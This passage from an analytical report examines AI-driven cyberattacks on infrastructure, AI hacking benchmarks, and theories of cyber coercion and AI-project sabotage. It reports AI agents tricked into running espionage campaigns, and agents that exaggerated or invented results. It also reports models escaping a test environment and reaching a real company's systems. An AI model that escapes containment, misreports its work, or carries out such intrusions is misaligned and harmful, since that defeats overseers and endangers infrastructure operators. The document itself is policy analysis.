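France's account of the October attacks is the best supported. It comes from a joint report by the country's cybersecurity agency, its military cyber command and two intelligence services, and American agencies had already linked the unit it blames to attacks on industrial controllers. DomainTools cautions that nobody outside the French government has verified the evidence. The Russian-aligned groups' video contained only public details, so anyone who had followed the news could have made it. The Romanian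 director is right that the attacks did not require a state's resources, but a state could still have used such easy methods.

The French report does not cover the November attacks, and different people may have carried out the two waves. The first wave had been in the news for three weeks before the second, so somebody else could have copied it.

No demand on France or any other government has come to light. The Jerusalem Post's *France suspects Iran-backed hackers in mass refrigeration attack* places the October attacks among wider cyberattacks linked to the conflict with Iran, so French officials may have had some idea what Tehran disliked. But Iran had not claimed the attacks or told France how to prevent another, so France did not know what complying would mean and had no reason to think it would make another attack less likely. The French cybersecurity agency describes the incidents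 as part of a campaign to destabilise France that has lasted at least six years.

So far the attacks have hardened French policy towards Iran. *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) reports that officials promised consequences. France summoned the Iranian ambassador and said it would seek European sanctions, and prosecutors requested arrest warrants for the head of the unit and two deputies. No government has announced a concession to Iran or Russia in response to the attacks.

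Nobody has shown that the hackers used AI in either wave, and they did not need it to log in with a default password.

### The water attacks, 2026

The evidence about AI is less simple for the attacks on American water systems that summer. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* describes attacks on internet-connected controllers. Hackers changed passwords and network addresses, and some utilities had to run their equipment by hand. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the hackers affected water pressure in some towns, and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Both articles report suspicions that the hackers were Iranian, but TechRadar calls the attribution uncertain.

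Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The *Telegraph*, which first reported the attack, said the shutdown did not affect the wider power supply. A specialist at the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same hackers were behind the British and American attacks.

On 19 August American agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts to attack a common type of industrial controller. Sabin reports that these controllers had played a key role in the water attacks. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies had not identified the hackers, who were using the scripts to explore targets and develop their capabilities. There is good evidence that somebody has used AI to prepare attacks on this equipment,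 but nobody has publicly shown that an AI-written script changed the water pressure in any American town. There is also no sign that an autonomous cyber agent chose the targets or ran the operation.

As with the refrigerators, the attackers are not known to have made any demand or won any change in American policy. Changing the passwords gave the hackers something to trade, as DarkSide had with its decryption key. But the utilities could keep the water running by hand, and a government that offered to hand over the new passwords would have had to admit its role in the attack.

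## How AI changes the cost and reach of attacks

Until recently, a government that wanted to attack another country's infrastructure had to find and pay a lot of skilled people. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sorts hacking operations into five levels according to the most people and money an attacker can devote to one of them:

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Budget |
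|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur, over several days | 1 | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets, over several weeks | 1 | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insiders | 10 | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state, on an ordinary operation | 100 | $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 | $1 billion |

The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline was roughly a level 3 operation, and Stuxnet presumably belongs at level 5. In 2017 Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University researcher, estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost its makers much more than it cost Iran to deal with, and that each side valued success at around a hundred times what it spent. The people who approved the attack therefore probably did not worry much about the price. If that is right, cheaper hacking matters less to a great power with an urgent goal than to a state that could never have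 assembled a team for such an attack.

Levels 3 and 4 both cost $100,000 per person, but level 5 costs $1 million per person. The extra money presumably pays for things other than hackers' time, such as the equipment that Stuxnet's makers reportedly bought to destroy in tests. If so, AI that does hackers' work would save a larger share of the cost at levels 3 and 4 than at level 5.

The researchers who coined the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, set the minimum at level 3. To qualify, an agent must be able to attack well-defended networks unsupervised for weeks or longer. It must also keep itself running, which includes obtaining computers to run on, coordinating copies of itself and avoiding shutdown. None of the systems described below has done all of this.

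### What AI can replace

A large operation requires labour, time, specialist knowledge and sustained effort to keep access to the hacked systems. AI has made the most progress in replacing labour. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how one hacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The hacker used two commercial AI tools to explore hundreds of servers and refine the attacks, but still directed every stage. CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most from AI, because they know enough to catch its mistakes but have lacked the staff to work on this scale.

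Saving time at one stage may not shorten the whole operation much. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, reaching the control systems took only five of the nineteen months, and learning to use them took the other fourteen. If AI agents had made the first stage ten times as fast, the operation would still have taken fourteen and a half months. If they had also halved the second stage, it would have taken seven and a half. Most of the possible time saving is therefore in learning how the industrial equipment works, the stage for which there is the least evidence about AI.

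That learning requires knowledge that is often hard to find in writing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that AI models did much worse on tasks with few examples in their training data, such as working out how an unfamiliar program operates. The controllers in a particular power station may well pose the same problem. A model can read the manuals faster than an engineer, but it can't deduce from them how one ageing turbine behaves when misused, and it can't disable a safety valve that has no computer in it.

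Keeping access to a hacked network is tedious work that seems well suited to automation. An AI agent could regularly test stolen logins, as Volt Typhoon's hackers seem to have done, and look for another way in when a login stopped working. It could do this at hundreds of companies at once. But each check gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion. Public tests of AI agents have so far lasted hours or days, so they provide almost no evidence on whether an agent could stay hidden in a network for a year.

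### Two spying campaigns

In a Chinese campaign disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, hackers used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, explain that the hackers deceived the model by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The model then explored networks, exploited flaws, stole passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the data it took. Humans stepped in at only a few decision points.

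Since the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. In practice the gain was smaller because people had to check the model's results, some of which it had exaggerated or invented. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers' other tools were mostly simple and freely available. Woodward and Rogoyski report that outside analysts saw the coordination and the volume of activity as the new elements.

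The second campaign was much larger. The security company CrowdStrike described it on 29 October 2026 in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a hacking group linked to the Chinese state. The group used Artex, free software that coordinates several AI agents. Its developers built it for penetration testing, in which a company has its own network attacked to find weak points. According to CrowdStrike, the agents ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek and another commercial model.

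Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and a European prime minister's office. A human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour. With Artex, the AI tool, CrowdStrike saw the rate exceed 1,500, which is more than 37 times as many. The command rate doesn't measure how much an attack achieves, and an agent may waste many of its commands.

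By the headline count, Vapor Panda got into about 140 organisations, or 70% of its targets, but this includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the hackers had succeeded. Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026) mentions at least nine confirmed compromises, so the confirmed success rate could be far below 70%. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that no government or victim had confirmed the company's account.

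CrowdStrike does have unusually direct evidence of how the agents worked. The machine that controlled them sometimes exposed its own files to the internet, and the company recovered transcripts of what the agents had done. (A state that can attack 200 organisations at once can evidently still forget to secure its own server.)

*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes one human operator directing a hierarchy of AI agents. The agents shared what they learned, tried another route when blocked, and avoided machines with security software. In one intrusion, they read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, for planning alone. At 30 cents per million tokens, which is a guess, that would cost about $420. Even ten times that amount would be trivial for a state.

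Both campaigns were for spying. Vapor Panda's targets included American organisations in the nuclear sector, but there is no report that it tried to reach a reactor's controls or damage anything. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that the agents were using known methods at an unfamiliar speed and scale.

Spying also suits this kind of mass campaign better than coercion does. A spy who fails to get into one foreign ministry can read another's email, whereas an attacker who wants to black out a region may need to get into particular companies. Suppose the 70% success rate applied independently to each of ten grid companies. The chance of getting into all ten would be less than 3%, but if any seven were enough, it would be about 65%. So cheap agents help most when a plan can still work after some break-ins fail, and an attacker can make that more likely by breaking into more companies than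 it needs.

The main obstacle to the $100 billion blackout that GovAI described was organisational, but Vapor Panda has shown that a few people can now run the intrusion part of such an operation, at least against office networks.

### Tests on company networks

Controlled tests can measure what a model does without human help. In the NCSC's results from March 2026, the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack, at about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress on it. No public model completed the whole attack, and defenders could detect the models fairly easily.

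The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has since published results for several simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version later completed it in six of ten.

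The institute built its hardest network, Zero Energy, with help from the NCSC. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with power stations. It represents the office IT of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier networks the testers had deliberately left a route for the model to find, but in this one they left none. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed:

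| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A successful run cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At $168 per run, a level 2 operation's budget would pay for about 60 runs, and a level 3 operation's for nearly 6,000. A real attacker would have other expenses, such as staff and computers that nobody can trace to it. It would also need a model that does not refuse to help, since the institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version.

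The models were given only a high-level goal. The institute says they succeeded by doing "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. Dubber and Lazar had judged such independent decision-making the weakest part of an autonomous attack, but GPT-6.2 Astra now does it reliably, at least on one simulated office network.

Zero Energy was easier than a real target. Nobody was watching the network, so the test did not measure whether a model could evade a security team or keep its access afterwards. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so although they had no passwords, they started much as if somebody had already broken in. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models move through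 a network than of how well they get into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately.

It is hard to know how much difference a security team would have made. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which human testers from CISA got into both a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly detected and blocked them, but the government organisation failed to act on its own security alerts. An agent as good as GPT-6.2 Astra might have failed at the water facility and succeeded at the government organisation.

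Better agents may also be harder to detect than the noisy ones of early 2026. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 22 short tasks covering network attacks, finding flaws, and evading detection, and the model solved 20 at least once. This result is a reason not to rely on the NCSC's earlier finding, though evading detection in a short exercise is much easier than hiding from a competent team for months.

AI models have also broken into a real company without being asked to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained login details, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who failed to contain the models, and object to press accounts of AI "going rogue".

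This and the Zero Energy result count against the same paper's claim that AI exploits existing gaps but does not yet create access where security is sound. The claim fits most real attacks so far, but it looks doubtful as a description of what the best models can do.

### Planning an attack on industrial equipment

None of this involved operational technology (OT). In October 2026 Frenos, a company that sells security products to industrial operators, published a test of ten AI models on planning attacks against OT. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the test included nearly 17,000 trials, of which 2,520 required a complete attack plan. The models received information about a target and had to work out the steps to achieve a particular objective.

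Three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts, and the others did far worse. Three of these that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded only 18 to 32% of the time. Among open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded 36% of the time and the best American one 5%.

It is odd that an open-weight model beat three of the most advanced ones. Some models may have refused to help, but outsiders cannot easily check because Frenos did not name the models. The company also has a commercial interest in alarming results, although it says its setup was simple and that a better one might have raised the scores.

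The more important limit is that the models planned from information somebody had given them. Getting that information can be the longest part of a real operation, as it was in Ukraine. The models also did not have to carry out their plans. A plan that looks right may fail because a controller runs an older version of its software, or because an engineer notices a strange reading and switches to manual control.

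At least one independent test has required models to act as well as plan. The AI Security Institute's Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and for some time no model could complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten tries. This is better evidence than Frenos's, because the institute has nothing to sell and the model had to get through the whole exercise, though the system was still a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably do better, given its progress on office networks, but it has no published result on Cooling Tower.

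Irregular's flaw-finding tests use real hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in these tests, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a flaw in a controller would be a useful step towards sabotage, but the attacker would still have to know what to make the controller do.

### Causing physical damage

Nobody has publicly shown an autonomous agent causing physical damage to infrastructure, either in a real attack or in a test on a working plant. The closest real case is the attack on American water systems in summer 2026, but the only evidence of AI use there is that somebody used AI-written scripts against the same type of controller. AI can break into real networks, and it can plan industrial attacks and sometimes complete them in simulation, but physical damage by an autonomous agent is still a forecast.

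The British government expects that to change soon. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An attack of some kind seems likely by then, since hackers already use AI for most other purposes, but whether it would do serious damage is much less certain.

AI may at first help crude physical attacks more than sophisticated ones. The hackers behind the French refrigeration attacks needed only the default passwords. AI agents could search continuously for badly protected equipment in many countries at once, then change its settings without understanding it very well. A small team might cause thousands of minor failures in a night this way, though such attacks would not destroy a power station.

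Such attacks would be hard to control. Sabin points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even an unsuccessful attempt may interrupt a service. An agent meant only to explore a water company's network could accidentally shut something down. In Maschmeyer's terms, the attacker would trade control for speed and intensity.

An attacker who wants a precise and lasting effect still needs to know the machinery, and probably needs some of it to practise on. AI can reduce the number of engineers who must study the plant, but it does not lower the price of practice equipment such as a spare transformer. AI may therefore cut costs most for a brief blackout, which mostly requires access and an understanding of the controls, and least for a precise, lasting attack like Stuxnet.

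### Who can use it

The most capable models belong to a few companies, and governments can restrict who uses them. In June 2026 the United States told Anthropic to get licences before letting any foreigner use its two most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. A state that planned its attacks around an American model could lose access to it in the same way, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

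Open-weight models do not have this weakness, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a state has already downloaded. They are less capable, but the gap is not huge. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company network that took 32 steps. It completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best American models completed it six or seven times in ten and reached step 28.5 on average. The gap was wider on a set of 41 tasks that tested exploiting recent flaws in a web browser component. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on about twenty tasks.

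An attacker that can make many attempts may accept a low success rate. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, seven independent attempts would give a better than even chance that at least one succeeds. This works only if defenders don't notice the failures or don't act on them.

Less capable attackers are already using cheap models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to free hacking software and "cheap, capable open models". The agency is most concerned about the program Artex. Besides Vapor Panda, an unidentified group used it to steal data from South Korean financial institutions, according to CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). CrowdStrike counted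 roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 by partway through October. Part of that rise may come from better detection, since the company was presumably looking harder by then.

The NCSC adds that these tools don't exploit new weaknesses or let a typical attacker do anything they couldn't do before. This fits the campaigns seen so far and supports the view that AI has mainly reduced the effort that existing attacks take. That can still change who attacks and how often. A state with ten competent hackers might now run several level 3 operations instead of one, and a state with two might run its first.

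Full HACCAs may also arrive sooner than 2028 to 2030, the dates suggested by the researchers who defined them. That forecast was based partly on an AI Security Institute estimate that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. The institute has since shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to gentic.news. At the faster rate, the same progress would take about three-fifths as long, which would move the forecast to 2027 or 2028. But the estimate comes from hacking tasks, so it is a poor guide to when an agent could stay hidden for months or operate a power station's controls well enough to damage something on purpose.

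## Whether AI makes the threat itself stronger

The researchers who coined the term HACCA expect AI agents to change coercion very little, even though the agents may soon let a state do far more damage to a rival's infrastructure. They accept that AI removes one obstacle, since most cyberattacks have hurt too little to change a government's policy. But secrecy remains a problem, because a state that reveals one agent may give away the methods the others use to break in. The rival may also doubt that the state would launch an attack that risked escalation and harm to its own economy. The researchers therefore expect governments to keep using conventional and nuclear weapons for serious threats, and to use agents to wear each other down with frequent, limited attacks.

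They do think hacking is well suited to signaling restraint. A government that answers a provocation with a cyberattack instead of an air strike shows that it wants to avoid a war. But this works because the cyberattack does less harm, so more destructive AI agents would make the signal less convincing.

### A weapon that replaces what it loses

*The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI can make cyberattacks as coercive as physical force. Daria Bahrami works at Dreadnode, a company that builds AI hacking agents, and Amy Chang leads AI threat research at Cisco.

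In their view, the secrecy problem arises because human hackers have a limited stock of exploits and lose each one they reveal. If an AI system constantly found new flaws and new ways in, the state could reveal any one of them to show its rival that it can always get back in, and the rival could not prevent this by repairing that flaw. The same system could watch the target's networks and adapt when a company replaced its equipment, so the state would not lose access without noticing.

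Bahrami and colleagues also expect the damage to last longer, because agents could cause new faults faster than engineers repair the old ones. If agents cause ten faults a day and engineers repair eight, the backlog grows by two a day. They think the ratio of faults to repairs makes the comparison between a cyberattack and a physical strike "calculable rather than metaphorical". But they propose to measure the speed of attack with AI benchmarks, which don't count faults per day. They acknowledge that nobody has tested recovery from such an attack on a regional grid.

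Bahrami and colleagues' best evidence on regaining access comes from Iran. A cyberattack disabled about 80% of the country's petrol stations, which number at least 4,300, in October 2021, and another disabled about 70% in December 2023. They attribute both attacks to Israel. The second succeeded even though Iran had had two years to improve its security, so Iran had good reason to believe a third was possible. Yet Bahrami and colleagues report no confirmed change in Iranian behavior. They think Israel needs AI to keep access to so many Iranian targets at once, but they infer this from the number of targets, and at least the first attack came before capable AI agents existed.

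They list six weaknesses of cyber weapons, the last being a poor record at coercion, and argue that coercion will work to the extent that AI fixes the other five. Those five all concern whether the weapon works. But a threat can also fail because the target doubts that the coercer would carry it out, or expects to suffer even if it complies, and a more reliable weapon does not solve either problem.

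### Spending access as proof

The HACCA paper's forecast weakens part of its own case. It predicts that agents will make access easier to gain and keep, so that states can treat footholds as "more expendable". A state with expendable footholds can risk revealing a few as proof.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has agents inside 20 power companies and needs any ten of them for a planned blackout. It reveals three footholds, leaving 17. If the defenders learn enough to remove 30% of the rest, about 12 remain, and the state can still carry out its threat. If the agents got in everywhere by the same method and the defenders remove 70%, only about five remain, and the state has to break into more companies before its deadline. A coercer therefore needs varied methods as well as many footholds, and an AI that finds new flaws easily could supply both.

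But footholds that are easy to gain do not prove much. AI has made the most progress at breaking into office networks, and a target that sees three such break-ins learns that its office networks are insecure, which it probably already knew. To prove its threat convincingly, the state would have to show that it can operate the equipment in a power station. Developing that ability still takes long study of the particular plant, so the state would be reluctant to reveal it. AI has eased the secrecy problem for access to networks, but the problem is nearly as bad as before for the ability to cause physical damage.

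### What public tests prove

Test results offer another kind of proof. When the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run, foreign governments learned what the model could do without any American agency having to reveal a foothold. Like a missile shown on television, the test displayed a capability, and it may be more convincing because a government body outside the United States ran it. Bahrami and colleagues hope that benchmarks will let analysts track hacking ability as rigorously as they track missile ranges.

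An AI agent's test score is weaker evidence of what a state can attack than a missile's range, which shows which cities the missile can reach. The score does not show which companies' networks the agent has entered, whether it could evade a security team or damage a turbine, or whether a government has a version of the model without safeguards. The target can also use a similar model to look for weaknesses in its own networks.

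Benchmark scores can also understate a model's hacking ability. Bahrami and colleagues cite research in which leading models scored around 50% or less on standard hacking benchmarks. The same researchers then organised models into a team of agents called ARTEMIS, which came second overall when compared with ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. A government that relied on the benchmark scores would have underestimated the threat, making it harder for another state to coerce.

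Public results also make bluffing easier. Once everyone knows that the best models can break into well-protected networks, any state with such a model can plausibly claim to be inside a rival's grid. The rival should worry more about the technology, but the results don't help it tell which enemies have actually prepared an attack.

### The compliance model with a stronger weapon

In the earlier model, the largest concession a threat can win is (s × w − q) × D, where D is the damage, s is the chance that the attack would work, w is the chance that the coercer would launch it, and q is the chance of an attack even if the target complies.

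Suppose AI raises D to $40 billion and s from 0.5 to 0.8. These figures are invented too.

| | D | s | w | q | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10 billion | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | $2 billion |
| Stronger weapon | $40 billion | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | $15.2 billion |
| Coercer fears retaliation | $40 billion | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1 | $4 billion |
| Coercer cannot promise restraint | $40 billion | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | $7.2 billion |
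| Both problems | $40 billion | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.3 | None |

If w and q stay the same, the threat becomes more than seven times as valuable. This slightly overstates the gain, because a weapon that works more often also puts a target that complies at greater risk. If the coercer is as likely as before to attack after compliance, q rises to 0.16 and the limit falls to $12.8 billion.

A more serious difficulty is that the target's estimate of the chance of a launch (w) probably falls as the damage (D) rises, because an attack that does $40 billion of damage invites much heavier retaliation than one that does $10 billion. If w drops to 0.25, the threat is worth $4 billion. If it drops below about 0.19, the threat from the better weapon is worth less than the original one.

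Autonomy could also raise q. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that autonomy and speed can make a threat more believable if the state can show them. But they can undermine reassurance. A target has little reason to comply if it thinks the coercer cannot recall its agents, or that they will do the damage before anyone can stop them. The HACCA researchers add that agents might imitate another country's hackers, down to their language and working hours. Someone else could then attack a target that had complied, and the target would conclude that the coercer had broken its word.

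When both problems occur together, the chance of an attack is 0.2 if the target refuses and 0.3 if it complies, so complying is more dangerous. In the other cases, AI still leaves the coercer better off than in the original example. That supports Bahrami and colleagues more than the sceptics, at least for modest demands. But keeping an ally or a province is worth far more than $4 billion or even $15 billion.

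### Automatic retaliation

A state could try to raise w by automating the decision to retaliate. Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate without human input if its country lost its leaders or its connection to cyberspace. They borrow the idea from nuclear strategy and think it would appeal particularly to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

After an enemy destroys a government, the survivors may see no point in retaliating, since that cannot bring the government back, or they may have no means of ordering retaliation. An enemy that expects this has less to fear. A system that retaliates without an order brings w close to 1, and the strong weapon in the table could then deter an enemy from something worth up to $28 billion to it. But an enemy prepared to overthrow a government may well value doing so at more than that. The system is also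 useless for compellence, since it acts only after its owner has suffered a catastrophe.

A cyber dead hand, whose AI agents wait inside an enemy's networks, deters only enemies who know about it. Once its owner announces it, the enemy can spend years searching for the agents. A nuclear missile remains usable however well the enemy maintains its computers, but a cyber dead hand depends on access to those computers, which is lost over time. The agents could keep renewing this access, but doing so might reveal them. The owner cannot safely rehearse the full attack on the enemy's real power grid, so it may not find out that the system has stopped working.

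False alarms are a bigger danger. An agent hidden in a foreign network cannot see whether its government has fallen. It might have to infer this from silence, such as a missed regular message from home, but a broken cable would also stop messages. The enemy's security staff could even set off the attack by blocking the messages as suspicious traffic, without knowing what they were. If the chance of a false alarm were 5% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40%. False alarms raise q, because the enemy may suffer the attack even if it leaves the other country alone. The owner could make the agents wait longer before acting, but then defenders would have more time to remove them after a real attack on the owner.

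Dubber and Lazar answer a more general objection, that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. They point out that software can interpret network traffic more easily than a battlefield because the traffic follows well-specified rules. They also note that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. This is good evidence that crude software can be destructive. But a dead hand has to recognise the fall of a government and then hit only the right country, whereas NotPetya spread to others.

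### Threatening a rival's AI projects

A different proposal would threaten the AI projects themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper's concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that had it alone might dominate all the others, and a country that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start by secretly disrupting a model's training, then move to open cyberattacks and eventually physical attacks on data centres. If every government expects this, none should try to race ahead.

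A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is easier to believe than a threat to black out a city. If the threat of a blackout fails to win a concession, carrying it out gains the coercer little, but wrecking an AI project reduces the danger it poses whether or not the rival gives in. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as pre-emption and argues that it depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. MAIM is a form of deterrence by denial, with brute force available if the threat fails.

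Critics doubt that sabotage would work well enough. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers monitor training closely and can go back to a saved version if someone interferes. In the war games the paper describes, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that protecting everything would take time and money away from the race. The HACCA researchers see the usual secrecy problem here, because a rival cannot easily verify that a hidden cyberattack on its data centres would succeed.

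Even effective sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote RAND researchers who object that halting a project is about as bad for a state as losing it to an attack. A state that refuses to halt also has a chance of keeping the project, because the sabotage might fail. It might still halt to avoid wasting money. But if a project cost $200 billion and success were worth $1 trillion, going ahead would pay on average unless sabotage had more than an 80% chance of succeeding. If success were worth $10 trillion, the chance would have to be above 98%. For a prize as large as world dominance, sabotage would have to be nearly certain to succeed. MIRI concludes that states would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, which would make escalation more likely.

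Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping development. A rival might avoid the riskiest methods, especially handing AI research over entirely to AI, if it knew they would provoke the worst sabotage. This is a more promising use of the threat, because the demand is smaller and the rival can comply without abandoning AI.

The rival still needs to know what it must not do, and the state making the threat needs to be able to see whether the rival has done it. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, the launch of a nuclear attack. Companies, by contrast, automate their research gradually. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that foreign governments would find progress hard to observe reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of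 sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI finds this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without exact limits. They cite American generals, who have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive, and note that nobody has taken down the American grid.

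Uncertainty about the line is more dangerous when the planned response is to strike first. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. He fears that each government would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoia and attack because it misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence creates this danger anyway, and that agreed limits and inspections would reduce it. Mazarr would rather governments promised not to attack each other's AI projects and made their own societies more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, because it would not disrupt American progress in AI.

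Better computer security might make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, the threat would depend on missiles alone. A state would then have no mild first step to show it was serious.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the odds in a case where the United States leads in AI and China tries to stop it. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and the second step requires China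 to carry out attacks, so in much of the 25% the threat alone would already have failed.

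## Why states may build these systems and what holds them back

A government could doubt that cyber coercion works and still want autonomous cyber agents. It could use the same agents to spy, steal money, help an army or harass an enemy, and it may build them only because it expects its rivals to. Most accounts of these motives come from analysts, who infer them from what the agents could do. The United States has said more publicly about its plans than most countries have, and its officials mostly talk about defence and war.

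### What governments have said and funded

The main American document is the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March. In it, the administration promises to adopt "agentic AI", meaning AI that works towards a goal by itself, in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". The disruption would probably target the networks that foreign hackers work from, because the administration also promises to dismantle those. It threatens to "raise the costs" of aggression against Americans, which is a form of deterrence, but it does not propose threatening anybody's power or water supply.

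The Trump administration's cyber strategy is only a few pages long. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy was released without the promised action plan, and that it was unclear whether the administration would seek new powers or money for offensive operations.

US Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking, requested $138 million for its AI programme for fiscal 2027, up from the $5 million it requested for fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The money is for both attack and defence. For attack, officials want AI to help choose targets and plan missions faster, so that the same staff can do more. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command is testing commercial AI and wants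 operators to be able to switch between models, including foreign ones.

These sums are small. The Pentagon's request includes $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, according to the news site MeriTalk, and Cyber Command's AI programme would cost less than 2% of that. The command expects its needs to fall to $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. A planned cut of two-thirds does not look like a headlong arms race, although successful projects may move to other budgets and secret ones may not appear at all.

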